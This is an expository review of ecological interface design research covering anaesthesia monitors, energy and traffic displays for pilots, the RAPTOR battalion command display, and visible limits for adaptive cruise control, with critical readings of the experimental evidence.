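Researchers are still testing auditory displays in simulators. *Electrocardiogram sonification accelerates detection of ST elevation myocardial infarction*, published in January 2026, reports a randomised feasibility trial in which medical students diagnosed a simulated heart attack sooner when they could hear the heart's electrical signal as well as see it.

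### From the simulator to the bedside

A few of these ideas have reached commercial equipment. Dräger, a German manufacturer, built amplified breathing sounds into an anaesthesia machine. Görges and Staggers found only two formally evaluated integrated visual displays on the market. One, in Dräger's Zeus workstation, was a variation of Blike's display. The design of Blike's display had started from a model of how experts diagnose shock, not from a work domain analysis.

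The other was a drug display from Utah, which GE Healthcare included in its software. It shows the predicted concentration of each drug where it acts in the body, which ordinary monitors don't measure. In a simulator, anaesthetists reached their target concentrations faster with the display and stayed closer to them. Decentrialz's *evaluation of drug display in critical care setting* lists a study with a July 2003 start date that was meant to check the display's drug models and then compare real anaesthetics given with and without it.

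The Ohmeda Modulus CD, an anaesthesia machine of the 1990s, could show six vital signs as a polygon. In a laboratory test, 13 trainee anaesthetists detected changes faster and more accurately with the polygon or a bar display than with numbers. But very few customers used the polygon, so the manufacturer dropped it from the next model. The scaling that kept the healthy shape regular may partly explain this, because it could make a dangerous change in one variable look small.

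More recent products and prototypes mostly come from other design traditions. *Design of a Novel Multifunction Decision Support Display for Anesthesia Care* (Tremper, Mace and colleagues, 2018) describes AlertWatch OR, which combines live monitor data with laboratory results and the patient's history. It shows organs as icons coloured green, yellow or red. An anaesthetist can see at a glance that a reading is out of range, but the colours do not show how a problem in one organ causes a problem in another. Employees of the vendor co-wrote the paper. *User Perceptions of Different Vital Signs Monitor Modalities During High-Fidelity Simulation* (Akbas, Said and colleagues, 2022) reports clinicians' opinions of an animated patient that represents vital signs. Its developers based the animation on user-centred design.

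According to Andrade and colleagues, the ordinary patient monitor has hardly changed in two decades, partly because clinicians fear that an unfamiliar display will cause errors. The bleeds missed in Jungk's study suggest that the fear is reasonable. The experiments did little to reduce it, since nearly all of them gave participants 45 minutes of training or less, and many took place in offices or laboratories. Clinicians also don't always prefer the display they do better with. In one study of intensive care nurses, 9 of 16 preferred the conventional equipment although they had made faster and more accurate decisions with the new displays.

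These displays also face technical obstacles. The first Utah pipe display needed readings from a pulmonary artery catheter, which most anaesthetists do not use routinely, so Albert and colleagues also tested a version without those readings. Some displays combine data from monitors, ventilators and drug pumps, but these devices may have no way to exchange data. In *Dissecting Complexity*, Schouten finds that many promising medical technologies never get beyond pilot projects, most evidently in operating rooms, where workflows and hierarchies are complex.

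Showing that a display benefits patients would also be expensive. An incident that occurs once in 1,000 operations would come up only about ten times in a trial of 10,000, or five times with each display. Researchers use simulators because they can produce such an incident whenever they need one, but participants expect something to go wrong, whereas an anaesthetist in a hospital may go months without seeing such an incident.

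## Energy, terrain and traffic displays on the flight deck

Engineers understand an aircraft's motion far better than anyone understands a patient's body, and can calculate most of its limits. Pilots also diagnose less than plant operators do. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that after a failure, pilots reconfigure the aircraft, find somewhere to land and leave the repair to mechanics. Ecological displays for the flight deck therefore mostly help pilots plan and control the aircraft's path. Much of this research comes from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands.

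### Trading height for speed

An aircraft of mass m at height h and speed V has the total energy

E = mgh + ½mV²

where g is 9.81 m/s². The first term is potential energy and the second is kinetic energy. The engines' thrust T pushes the aircraft forward and the air's drag D holds it back. If the aircraft climbs at an angle γ, part of its weight holds it back too:

m dV/dt = T − D − mg sin γ

Multiplying by V, and using the fact that V sin γ is the rate of climb, gives

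dE/dt = (T − D)V

Total energy therefore rises only when thrust exceeds drag. Pilots control thrust with the throttle and can add drag by lowering the flaps or the landing gear. The elevator, a hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down, has little effect on drag in the short term, so it mainly converts height to speed or speed to height.

Dividing an aircraft's total mechanical energy by its weight gives its "energy height", h + V²/2g, which expresses potential and kinetic energy in metres. An aircraft that slows from 70 to 60 m/s without losing energy gains (70² − 60²) / (2 × 9.81), or about 66 m of height. Slowing from 140 to 130 m/s gains it about 138 m.

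Separate readings of height and speed hide this exchange. Suppose an aircraft on approach should be at 500 m and 60 m/s:

| Height | Speed | Energy height | What the pilot needs to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 434 m | 70 m/s | Correct | Raise the nose and trade the extra speed for height |
| 434 m | 60 m/s | 66 m too low | Add thrust and climb |
| 500 m | 70 m/s | 66 m too high | Reduce thrust or add drag |

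The altimeter reads the same in the first two rows, but only the second requires more thrust. To work this out from the instruments, a pilot would have to square the speeds. Müller, Manzey and colleagues (2015) explain in *Implementing Energy Status in Head-Down Cockpit Displays* that pilots instead memorise combinations of nose angle and engine power, interpolate between them and correct by trial and error. This is demanding when something unusual happens. Mistakes matter most near the ground. Van den Hoven, de Jong and colleagues (2010) write in *Investigation of Energy Management during Approach* that many accidents during approach and landing involve too much or too little energy.

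### The total-energy flight-path display

In *Theoretical Foundations for a Total Energy-Based Perspective Flight-Path Display*, Amelink, Mulder and colleagues (2005) used the abstraction hierarchy to analyse manual flying and identified energy as the link between the pilot's controls and the goals for speed and height. The energy balance resembles the one in DURESS, but the graphic looks quite different. Because cockpits have little free screen space and the designers also wanted to relate energy to where the aircraft was going, they added energy information to an existing display called a tunnel in the sky, a row of frames drawn in perspective along the planned route. A flight-path marker shows where the aircraft is heading relative to the tunnel.

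One addition is a line parallel to the horizon that marks the energy angle. For small angles,

energy angle = (T − D) / mg = γ + (dV/dt) / g

The aircraft is speeding up if the line is above the flight-path marker and slowing down if it is below. If drag exceeds thrust by 8 per cent of the aircraft's weight, for example, the line sits 4.6 degrees below the horizon. On a 3-degree descent, the aircraft then slows by about 0.27 m/s every second. To hold the speed, the pilot adds thrust until the line meets the marker.

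The other addition is the energy reference profile, a second track that runs along the sides of the tunnel. Its distance below the tunnel's centre is the excess speed converted to height. For the aircraft at 434 m and 70 m/s, the track lies 66 m below the centre, at the aircraft's height, so the pilot can see that the total energy is correct. For the aircraft at 500 m and the same speed, the track is in the same place, but the aircraft is above it and has energy to lose. Farther ahead, the track and the tunnel bend together where the planned path changes at constant speed, and separate where the planned speed changes.

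Amelink, van Paassen and Mulder (2003) reported in *Total Energy-Based Perspective Flight Path Display* that pilots in a preliminary evaluation could fly approaches using only the energy information. But Amelink's early experiment had just two pilots, and they steered the flight-path marker along the energy track and the energy line along the tunnel, when they should have done the reverse.

Van den Hoven and colleagues gave the line and its track the same colour to prevent this, then tested the display on seven professional pilots in a simulator. Each pilot flew six approaches with it and six with an ordinary tunnel display that marked the target speed. Overall, the pilots kept closer to the planned total energy with the energy display, but their workload was higher. They also held their speed more accurately on continuous descents, where the speed changed gradually, but not on approaches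 with level steps and sharper decelerations. Four pilots preferred the ordinary display, two preferred the energy display and one was neutral.

Even with the colours, pilots sometimes steered towards the energy track when they should have changed speed, because both tracks look like a path to follow. The energy display also lacked the target speed, and some pilots missed having it, so the comparison does not isolate the value of energy information. Van den Hoven and colleagues expected more training to reduce the workload. In their answers, the pilots favoured a combination of the two displays.

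Almost all the pilots liked that the energy line responded at once to the throttle, which suggests that the line may be more useful than the track. An experiment by Müller and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin partly supports this. Eleven airline pilots flew a simulated approach to Frankfurt with ordinary instruments and again with an energy line, a flight-path marker and a small extra display of energy and performance limits. The average speed error fell from 2.16 to 1.60 knots, but the height error hardly changed.

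The half-knot gain is small, but the pilots also divided their attention differently. The share of time they spent looking at the centre of the main display rose from 31 to 41 per cent, while the share on the speed scale fell from 13 to 10 per cent. The researchers worried that pilots might lose track of their actual speed and height, so they froze the simulation once and asked for the readings. They found no difference, but only seven pilots provided data, far too few to rule out a problem.

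Flaps and landing gear also change how quickly an aircraft can lose energy. In *Design and Evaluation of Vertical Situation Display Reflecting Aircraft Configuration Changes*, Van Geel, Borst and colleagues therefore designed a side-view display that shows how flaps and gear alter the aircraft's performance and energy limits.

### Landing a helicopter on a moving deck

A helicopter pilot landing on a ship has to lose nearly all approach speed by touchdown, while waves move the deck and the cockpit hides part of it. *Ecological design of augmentation improves helicopter ship landing maneuvers* (Morice, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2021) compares two additions to the pilot's view, a redrawn image of the hidden part of the deck and a gauge based on time to contact. Pilots can in principle see time to contact directly, as drivers can.

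The gauge showed how quickly τ, the time to reach the deck at the current speed, was changing. At constant speed, τ falls by one second every second, so its rate of change is −1. If a pilot brakes steadily at a rate a and stops exactly at the deck, the remaining distance at speed V is V²/(2a). Dividing by V gives τ = V/(2a). Because V falls at the rate a, τ changes at a rate of −0.5, which the gauge marked as the ideal value.

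Sixteen young adults with no flying experience tried to land a helicopter quickly and gently in a simulator. The gauge shortened their landings, improved their control of the helicopter's movement and made them more sensitive to changes in the rate. The task was much easier than a real landing because the helicopter could not turn or drift and followed a fixed path to the centre of the deck. Experienced pilots may already pick up this information unaided. The gauge draws on ecological psychology, but it marks a single ideal value, which makes it closer to a command than to a display of the options.

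### Which climbs will clear the terrain

Warning systems for terrain and traffic generally intervene late and give the crew instructions. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System on airliners, for example, alerts the crew about 48 seconds before a possible encounter and commands a manoeuvre at about 35 seconds. The crew can't see why the system selected that manoeuvre or whether another would work. The Delft displays instead show which manoeuvres are safe and leave the choice to the pilot.

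The terrain display starts with synthetic vision, a computer-drawn view of the landscape ahead, and adds a bar at the steepest climb angle the aircraft can sustain at full power. Clearing a ridge 600 m above the aircraft and 6 km away requires a climb of 5.7 degrees. If the aircraft can manage 7 degrees, the bar appears above the ridge and the pilot can climb over it. If it can manage only 4.5 degrees, the bar appears below the top of the ridge and the pilot has to turn. Other symbols show the climb available in a turn and the room needed to pull up.

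Borst, Mulder and van Paassen (2009), in *Ecological Synthetic Vision Display*, compared such overlays with an interface that issued commands. Pilots with the overlays were more aware of the situation and made better decisions in unanticipated events. The thesis summary *Supporting pilot terrain awareness through ecological interface design* likewise reports that pilots dealt safely with terrain conflicts, including unanticipated ones, and took a more active part in decisions.

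### Which speeds and headings will avoid traffic

Another aircraft is harder to display than terrain because it moves. Controllers and designers surround it with a protected zone, usually three to five nautical miles in radius, that others should stay out of. Whether you will enter the zone depends on your velocity relative to the other aircraft, but you control only your own velocity.

Suppose you are flying north at 200 m/s, and an aircraft 40 km north and 40 km east of you is flying west at the same speed. Relative to that aircraft, you are moving north-east, straight towards it, and will collide in 200 seconds. To stay five nautical miles (9.3 km) away from it, you have to change the direction of this relative motion by at least 9.4 degrees. If you keep your heading, you must slow to about 143 m/s or accelerate to about 280 m/s, and an airliner at cruising height could probably do neither.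 If you keep your speed, a turn of about 19 degrees is enough, and turning right takes you behind the other aircraft.

The display shows all these options at once. The relative velocities that lead into the zone form a wedge. Van Paassen and colleagues describe the designers' breakthrough as shifting the wedge by the other aircraft's velocity, so that pilots could compare it directly with an arrow showing their own velocity. Pilots need to keep the tip of the arrow outside the wedge and between their aircraft's minimum and maximum speeds. When there are several other aircraft, the display overlays a wedge for each. Early versions assumed instant turns, so a heading just outside the wedge could still lead to a conflict by the time the turn was complete. Later versions allow for the turn.

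The thesis *Ecological Approach to Pilot Situation Awareness* concludes that such a display can be as safe and effective as displays that mainly give explicit advice. This is a weaker result than the one for terrain, since the thesis's starting hypothesis was that ecological displays would improve safety. But it shows that pilots can manage without being told what to do. The wedge includes every velocity that will ever lead to a conflict, whether in one minute or several hours, and pilots in a later experiment found it hard to judge how urgent a conflict was.

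### Flying up to the limit

A display that shows where danger begins may encourage pilots to fly up to that limit. Rasmussen described how work tends to migrate towards the boundary of safe performance, and some critics concluded that ecological displays are inherently unsafe. Comans (2017), in *Visualizing Rules, Regulations, and Procedures in Ecological Information Systems*, took the objection seriously, partly because earlier Delft experiments supported it. When Borst and colleagues added climb performance to a terrain display in 2010, collisions fell to zero, but pilots who cleared the terrain did so by a significantly smaller margin.

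In the same year, Rijneveld and colleagues tested a side-view display of terrain and traffic with twelve professional pilots, half of whom used a simpler version. Those with the ecological display reported better awareness and a lower workload. They entered the traffic zone 3 times in 66 possible conflicts, compared with 5 for the other group. But they entered a 1,000-foot safety layer above the terrain 4 times in 42, while the other group never did. Nobody in either group crashed. With so few entries, the differences could be due to chance, though they are in the same direction as those in the other experiment.

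Comans blames the analysis behind the displays rather than the method. The designers had modelled mainly physical limits, but aviation also relies on margins that people choose, such as a minimum height above terrain. Comans proposes showing both the limits and the margins, and making them look different.

Showing only the margin would be simpler but could hide a way to escape danger. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 recovered from a steep dive only by straining the aircraft beyond its design limits, which damaged it but left it able to fly. A margin around traffic can be even more misleading, because an aircraft fills less than 0.001% of its protected zone. A pilot avoiding a mountain might sensibly cut through the edge of that zone, even allowing for wake turbulence.

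### Two tests of the margin

In Comans's first experiment, also published as *Risk Perception in Ecological Information Systems* (2014), sixteen pilots flew a simulated light aircraft that was low on fuel and had entered the wrong fjord, flying below the surrounding ridges. They had to climb out and reach a beacon. Their map gave a minimum safe altitude about 1,000 feet above the ridges. In half of the 256 runs, the display also showed this margin as an amber layer on top of the terrain.

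Pilots cleared the terrain by a significantly larger margin when they could see the layer. In the easier scenarios, they came within 900 feet of the ground in only about one run in 32. The effect was smaller in the harder scenarios, which required full power immediately. Pilots without the layer unknowingly passed within 500 feet of the terrain in about ten runs. This suggests that some of the low flying in earlier experiments came from difficulty judging height rather than a willingness to take risks.

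Pilots still flew up to a boundary when the layer was shown. In 29 per cent of the easier runs, they switched to adjusting power and pitch so that the flight path passed just above the amber. They used the new line much as others had used the old one, but with 1,000 feet to spare. A few deliberately cut through the top of the layer to shorten the route, which is the kind of informed choice Comans wanted to support. The graphic worked less well once an aircraft was deep in the margin, because amber then filled the upper part of the screen and made a small breach look serious. Comans suggests using several shades.

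The second experiment added margins and physical limits for both terrain and traffic to a side-view display. Eight experienced pilots and eight students each flew four conflicts, half of them with the new display and half with the old one. The new display did not increase terrain clearance. The only two margin breaches occurred with it, one by accident and one on purpose to gain height above the terrain. Flight paths varied less with the new display, which Comans takes as a sign that people understood the constraints better.

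Comans attributes the disappointing result to short training, unsuitable scenarios and too few participants. There was also hardly any room for improvement, since no pilot using the old display breached a margin. Rijneveld's pilots did breach margins with nearly the same display, but they had instructions to stay close to their flight plan, whereas Comans asked only for safe flying. Pilots may therefore approach a limit because the task rewards it, whether or not the display draws attention to the limit.

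## Work governed by intentions instead of physical laws

The minimum height a pilot keeps above a mountain is a constraint chosen by people, and an aircraft can physically fly below it. In some kinds of work, most constraints are like this. A hospital manager or a battalion commander also deals with physical things, but what happens depends largely on what people want, what they have agreed and which rules they follow.

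Rasmussen placed work domains on a range according to what makes them predictable. At one end are causal systems such as DURESS, which are governed by physical laws, so an operator can predict their behaviour from how their parts connect. At the other end are intentional systems, which are governed by goals, values, rules and agreements. An office also obeys physics, but Rasmussen and colleagues pointed out that such systems are too complex, and reorganise themselves too often, for anyone to predict them from their parts in time to make a decision. It is more practical to ask what the people involved value, what they are responding to and what they can do.

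Most workplaces fall somewhere between those governed by physical laws and those governed by intentions. Even in chess, the rules limit the legal moves in any position, but to predict the next move, a player also has to consider what the opponent is trying to do.

This affects what information people need. Henry Mintzberg found that senior executives preferred meetings, and even gossip, to statistics and status reports. Rasmussen and colleagues, who cite this finding, thought the preference sensible because talking to people is probably the best way to learn how their values are changing. But this is a problem for display designers, because sensors can't collect what executives learn from these conversations.

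### What takes the place of mass and energy

The top and bottom levels of the abstraction hierarchy carry over fairly easily. In a hospital, for example, the top level describes its purposes and the bottom level includes its beds. The second level needs a substitute for mass and energy. Rasmussen and colleagues suggested money and people, which are conserved by human convention much as mass is conserved by physical law: "you do not kill people or burn money". This level can also include information flows and priorities for choosing between competing functions.

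The table shows parts of their hierarchy for a hospital beside one for an army battalion from Hall (2009), in *RAPTOR*.

| Level | Hospital | Battalion |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Curing patients and doing research within economic, legal and ethical limits | Accomplishing the mission |
| Abstract function | Flow of patients and load on staff; cost of treatment, suffering and value to research | Allocating and spending people, equipment and supplies |
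| Generalized function | Diagnosis, surgery, medication | Understanding the situation, making decisions, issuing orders |
| Physical function | Treatment procedures, working of equipment | Weapon ranges, vehicle speeds, sensitivity of sensors |
| Physical form | Patients, staff, equipment and stocks of medicine | Positions of units, terrain, weather |

The third level of the battalion model lists what commanders do, which a work domain analysis is supposed to leave out. Functions such as moving, firing and resupplying would fit the method better.

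Naikar and colleagues illustrate how people can reason from the second level with a household that wants its income to exceed its expenses by 500 dollars a week. In an ordinary week, simple rules are enough, such as spending no more than 100 dollars on groceries and 80 on recreation. When an unexpected medical bill arrives, those rules no longer work, and the household has to reason from the balance between income and expenses. If the bill is 60 dollars, spending on groceries and recreation together has to fall from 180 dollars to 120.

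Savings equal income minus expenses whatever the household decides, just as an operator cannot change the conservation of mass that relates the water in a tank to what flows in and out. The 500-dollar target is a different kind of constraint because it lasts only as long as the household wants it to. If a large enough bill arrives, the household can decide to save less this week.

Naikar and colleagues blur this difference when they say that concepts at this level can be assumed to follow conservation laws, and give enjoyment as an example. People may value enjoyment all their lives, but that makes it stable rather than conserved. An operator can suspect a leak when water is missing from a mass balance, whereas a family's enjoyment can fall from one week to the next without having gone somewhere else.

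### A display for a battalion commander

Military command is the best-documented case. Bennett, Posey and Shattuck published a display called RAPTOR in 2008, and Hall describes its parts in detail. A map shows the terrain and both sides' positions. A timeline below it shows what each unit should be doing and when units have to coordinate. Other graphics show each side's remaining resources.

Bars show the remaining ammunition, fuel, personnel, tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles on the commander's own side. Each bar shrinks as the unit uses up the resource and changes colour at the army's standard thresholds: green from 85 per cent, amber from 70, red from 50 and black below that. A unit's icon on the map takes the colour of its scarcest resource, so a battalion with all its vehicles and people but only 69 per cent of its fuel appears red. This rule is sensible because extra ammunition cannot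 make up for a lack of fuel.

The commander can view a battalion, company, platoon or single vehicle. The choice of level matters because totals can hide shortages. If three equal companies have full tanks and a fourth has 40 per cent of its fuel, the battalion has 85 per cent and appears green, while the fourth company appears black.

Another graphic compares the strength of the two sides with a pair of horizontal bars and a line joining their ends, much like the DURESS funnel. US Army doctrine calls for a strength ratio of at least three to one when attacking a defended position, but the angle of the line shows the difference between the two strengths, not their ratio. Strengths of 30 against 10 and 60 against 40 produce the same angle, though only the first meets the doctrine. Trend graphs beside the bars show the ratio, plotting its planned and actual values over time.

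### Sixteen officers, two displays

Hall compared RAPTOR with a display modelled on FBCB2, the command system the US Army was using. Sixteen officers took part, eight with each display. Fifteen had served in Iraq or Afghanistan, and twelve had used a command system such as FBCB2. After about an hour of training, they had to answer every question correctly on a test of how their display worked.

Each officer then commanded a simulated battalion in two 25-minute scenarios, an attack in the desert and a raid on a town. The researchers paused each scenario three times to ask for a situation report with 22 items. The officers also had to report four pieces of critical information as they became available and choose one of three prepared plans when the conditions for it were met.

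| Average per officer | RAPTOR | FBCB2-style display |
|---|---|---|
| Report items correct, out of 22 | 21.5 | 11.9 |
| Time to complete a report | 198 s | 363 s |
| Critical information correct, out of 4 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Time to report critical information | 38 s | 108 s |
| Workload, rated from 1 to 7 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Times the officer consulted the printed orders | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| Time to choose a plan | 81 s | 94 s |

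All the differences except the last were statistically significant. Hall, Shattuck and Bennett (2012) concluded in *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control* that the ecological display was dramatically more effective than the existing one, though the officers had used a laboratory imitation of the existing display.

Even with sixteen people, the gaps are large enough to leave little doubt that officers could find information much faster with RAPTOR. It is less clear that this required an ecological display. With the other display, an officer who wanted the battalion's fuel level had to open a text report from each company and add up the figures. A plain table of totals would have saved much of that work. Officers also had five minutes to collect the information for each report, so some items may be missing because they ran out of time.

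The two displays also differed in the information they showed. RAPTOR showed the timeline, the alternative plans and the force ratio. Officers with the other display had to find the first two in their printed orders and calculate the third from figures there. The number of times officers consulted the orders therefore partly reflects a difference the researchers built into the displays.

The displays made no significant difference to officers' choice of plan, which is the task closest to a commander's main role. The choice was rule-based and required little judgement. In the attack, for example, it depended on which company team first opened a lane through the enemy's obstacles, and the orders specified which plan went with which team. The experiment did not test how officers would cope if none of the prepared plans fitted, which is the situation ecological interface design is meant for.

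An earlier experiment that Hall summarises comes a little closer to testing whether a display can convey intentions. Officers watched scenarios on one of two versions of RAPTOR and answered questions at critical points. Those with the fuller version referred to the mission plan 52 times, and the others 26 times. They evidently had the plan more in mind, but this does not show that they made better decisions.

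### Libraries, warships and factories

The BookHouse, which Annelise Mark Pejtersen designed for Danish public libraries in the 1980s, is much closer to the intentional end of the range. It helps people find novels. No law determines which novel will suit a reader, so Pejtersen studied what readers asked librarians for and classified books accordingly, by subject, setting, the author's intention and reading difficulty. The user moves through the rooms of an on-screen house and chooses a way of searching, such as browsing pictures.

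The author's intention, such as to amuse or to criticise society, connects a book to the reader's reason for wanting one, so it serves as a kind of means-ends link. But success is harder to score than in a plant, where it depends on whether the operator keeps the temperature in range, because two readers with the same request may reasonably want different books.

When Burns and her colleagues modelled naval command, they also had to decide where the work domain ended, what its purposes were and how to represent values. Other vessels come and go, and a warship may be fighting one month and rescuing people the next. Naikar and colleagues note that Burns's group, among others, entered laws and values themselves at the second level. Naikar's group generally prefers criteria for measuring performance, such as minimising collateral damage. That is more useful to an analyst, but it sets no limit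 that a designer could show on a display.

For a time, flexible manufacturing seemed a poor fit for the method. In a flexible factory, computer-controlled machines make several kinds of part, and a supervisor changes the order of work when the schedule slips. A part's route through the factory is a decision, whereas the pipes in a process plant are fixed. Several researchers who tried to apply the method to flexible manufacturing came to seriously doubt that it was suitable, including Upton and Doherty, who also worked on the grid display for a semiconductor factory.

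Designers at Wright State University in Ohio tried again with an interface called EcoFlex, which shows actual production against targets and lets the supervisor drag urgent parts forward with a mouse. In an early trial, EcoFlex and a text-based interface did not differ on most measures, so the designers made the simulated factory less predictable and increased the time pressure. The same six graduate students then each ran 32 shifts, eight with EcoFlex and eight with each of three variants that lacked the graphics, the mouse control or both.

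EcoFlex performed better in 32 of the statistically significant comparisons and worse in none. Another 28 significant differences were among the three variants. On measures of production, an interface with the graphics performed better in 38 of 41 significant comparisons. These counts overstate the evidence because many of the measures were different calculations of the gap between planned and actual output. Removing the graphics also removed some of the higher-level information, a problem also present in the DURESS experiments.

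Still, the result is reasonable evidence that the method can produce a useful display for a factory whose routes keep changing. It is weaker evidence that the method can handle intentions, because parts are physical objects that a computer can count, and the experimenters fixed the production targets for each shift. In a real factory, the targets might change halfway through the day because the sales department promised a customer an earlier delivery.

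### Whether an intention can be a constraint

A sceptic can object that a constraint should hold whatever the operator does, and intentions do not. People change their minds. They also disagree, so a hospital display that prioritises cutting costs may suit the administrators but not the nurses. People can also game a measure, whereas water behaves the same whatever the gauge shows. For example, a company commander with 69 per cent of their fuel might report 70 to avoid a red status.

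Burns, Naikar and Hajdukiewicz have all modelled military systems by treating values and rules as limits on action, alongside physical laws. A surgeon can physically operate without consent, but in practice the law rules it out, and a planner who ignores that will make useless plans. Many such rules outlast the equipment. Rasmussen and colleagues add that values shape behaviour even when nobody is thinking about them, because working practices that serve an organisation's goals tend to survive. People follow the practice in familiar situations, and the goal behind it matters again when something unusual happens.

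This reply seems right, but it makes the analysis harder to check. Two engineers who write the mass balance of a tank should get the same equation. Analysts, however, have to learn about values from documents, which tend to describe how work should be done, and from workers, who may offer reasons that are not the real ones, as Naikar and colleagues warn.

There is some evidence that people reason better when they can see the purpose of a rule. Rasmussen and colleagues cite an experiment by Wason and Johnson-Laird in which people chose which cards to turn over to test whether a rule was obeyed. About 13 per cent typically chose the right cards when the rule was that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. About 70 per cent did when the rule was that a supervisor must sign the back of any bill over 50 dollars. This supports displaying the reasons for rules, although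 choosing cards is very different from running a hospital.

Comans's amber layer above the terrain is probably the most direct test of a chosen constraint on a display. The layer kept pilots higher, although a few deliberately crossed it. People can therefore use such a constraint without treating it as a physical law, provided the display makes clear which kind of constraint it is.

Bennett and Flach reviewed three decades of research in 2019 and found that ecological displays had been remarkably successful where physical laws govern the work, but that researchers had largely ignored domains driven by intentions. RAPTOR does little to fill this gap, because it mostly shows fuel, ammunition and vehicles, which a commander can count.

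An adversary is a harder case than a colleague with different priorities, because an adversary gains by being unpredictable. Physical limits still constrain the enemy. A tank platoon 20 km away that can travel at 40 km/h needs at least half an hour to arrive, whatever its commander intends. A display can show that limit, but not whether the platoon will come. In Hall's attack scenario, a computer controlled the enemy tanks that struck the battalion's exposed northern flank, and the officers' printed orders had already described that move as the most dangerous one the enemy could make. A human opponent could have done something else, such as sending a few tanks north as a decoy to make the display misleading.

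## Displays for supervising automated controllers and vehicles

In the DURESS experiments, people set the valves and heaters themselves, so the display only had to show the plant. Someone supervising an automatic controller also needs to know what target it is holding and when it is about to reach its limits. The ecological display for the Leningrad drum-separators did not show this directly, and it helped operators less when the automatic level controller failed.

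A controller has no obvious place in a work domain model. Researchers have given it its own hierarchy, marked its share of the work on an ordinary hierarchy, or drawn its limits directly on the display. Adaptive cruise control is simple enough to show how these approaches differ.

Adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the car ahead, usually by radar, and adjusts the throttle and brakes to keep a set gap. Suppose it keeps a gap of 1.5 seconds, which is 37.5 m at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and can use a third of the car's braking power, or about 2.7 m/s². If the car is closing at speed v on a slower car a distance d ahead, and the slower car holds its speed, the braking needed to avoid a collision is

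a = v² / 2d

At a distance of 37.5 m, a closing speed of 10 m/s requires a deceleration of 1.3 m/s², which the system can supply. At 15 m/s, the required deceleration rises to 3 m/s², which exceeds the system's limit, but a driver who brakes hard can still slow down in time.

### Putting the automation into the model

Mazaeva and Bisantz (2007), in *On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis*, modelled a camera and its automated components as two separate systems, each with its own abstraction hierarchy. If the same method were applied to cruise control, one hierarchy would describe the car and the road, with the purpose of arriving without hitting anything. It would include the braking equation and the full power of the brakes. The other would describe the cruise control, which uses a radar, a computer and a third of the braking power to keep a constant gap. A designer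 comparing the two would see that the driver can still avoid a collision when the cruise control fails to keep the gap.

Mazaeva and Bisantz also analysed the camera with decision ladders, which are more commonly used to represent automation in cognitive work analysis. They found that the hierarchy shows which parts of the automation exercise control and what purposes they serve, while the ladders show how automated actions alternate with the user's.

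Researchers at the University of Waterloo proposed keeping a single hierarchy and a single ladder and shading whatever the automation does. They tried this on two share-trading systems. In one, a program prepares a batch of orders and the trader decides whether to submit it, so the upper levels of the hierarchy stay unshaded. In the other, an algorithm buys and sells repeatedly by its own rules, and the shading reaches up to the purpose of making a profit.

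The shading on the ladder changes when something unexpected happens. If the market crashes, a trader who was only watching the algorithm must work out what is happening and choose a new goal, while software continues to place the orders. The researchers noted that the algorithm probably handles small fluctuations well, so the problems that reach the trader are likely to be harder than usual.

For cruise control in ordinary traffic, the shading would cover everything from measuring the gap to adjusting the brakes. When the car ahead brakes very hard, the driver has to take over all of this within a few seconds. By comparing the two ladders, a designer can see what the driver will suddenly need to know, such as the gap and the closing speed. The shading shows who does what but not how the cruise control works, so the Waterloo researchers recommended modeling the automation separately where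 operators have to diagnose or repair it, and using shading where the division of work varies.

Drawing one ladder for routine work and another for a crisis still assumes that the analyst knows how the work will be divided, so Naikar and Elix's objection to shaded diagrams applies here too. They would start from all the work the automation can handle in any situation.

A vehicle may have several layers of automation. Van Paassen and colleagues describe vehicle control as nested loops. The inner loop keeps the vehicle stable over seconds, the middle one keeps it on its path over minutes, and the outer one manages the whole trip. Amelink's thesis, *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, gives each level of control its own hierarchy and nests these hierarchies. This shows how automating a lower level changes the functions above it.

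This helps a designer decide what to leave out of a display. A pilot avoiding a mountain needs to see the few seconds the aircraft takes to pull up, but a pilot planning a route hours ahead does not. However, automation sometimes takes over a middle loop before the inner ones. With a car's navigation device, for example, the driver still enters the destination in the outer loop and steers in the inner one. Leaving out the inner loops is also safe only while the automation that runs them works, and cruise control can fail in an inner loop.

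All of this work is modelling, and a clearer model does not guarantee a better display. The experiments come from designers who drew the limits on the screen.

### Cruise control with its limits on show

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, built a display for a small dashboard screen that combined three quantities in one yellow shape:

- The shape moves down as the gap to the car ahead, measured in seconds, gets shorter.
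- It grows taller as the time to collision falls.
- It grows wider as the closing speed rises.

The shape is a triangle, like a give-way sign, when the driver is catching up with the car ahead or matching its speed. It becomes a trapezoid when the car ahead pulls away. Fixed dashed lines mark the 1.5-second gap and the limit of the system's braking. A shape that extends past the braking lines means the cruise control can no longer slow the car enough. The driver sees the state of the road and the limits of the automation in one display.

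Seppelt and Lee tested the display in a driving simulator with 24 drivers, some with it and some without. Each driver made four 20-minute trips, two of them with cruise control available. In heavy traffic, the car ahead sometimes braked too hard for the system. In rain, the radar sometimes lost the car ahead for up to five seconds, and the cruise control sped the car up as if the road were clear. Each of these trips included 44 such failures, though drivers experienced them only when the system was on. Throughout, drivers also listened to descriptions of restaurants and answered questions about them.

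In traffic, drivers without the display had five collisions and those with it had none. Drivers with the display braked in response to more of the failures, and did so while the gap was still close to 1.5 seconds. Drivers without it reacted more slowly as the failures became more severe. The display did not seem to distract drivers. In the rain, those with the display answered the restaurant questions in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for drivers without it, and were no less accurate.

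Both groups used the cruise control about equally often when it was working properly. The drivers changed their behaviour mainly when the system reached its limit, which suggests that the display did not reduce collisions simply by making drivers nervous.

The other results are less clear. Seppelt and Lee sorted 163 occasions on which drivers took over from the cruise control into safe and unsafe ones. With the display, 38 of 87 were safe, compared with 27 of 76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The statistical test also treats the five collisions as independent, although one driver may have had more than one.

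The display did not help with the radar failures. Its colour faded as the rain grew heavier, and the shape froze whenever the radar lost the car ahead. Seppelt and Lee concluded that the fading had hidden the freezing, which was the real sign of failure. Drivers also tended to switch the cruise control off in the rain, so there were only 46 braking responses to analyse.

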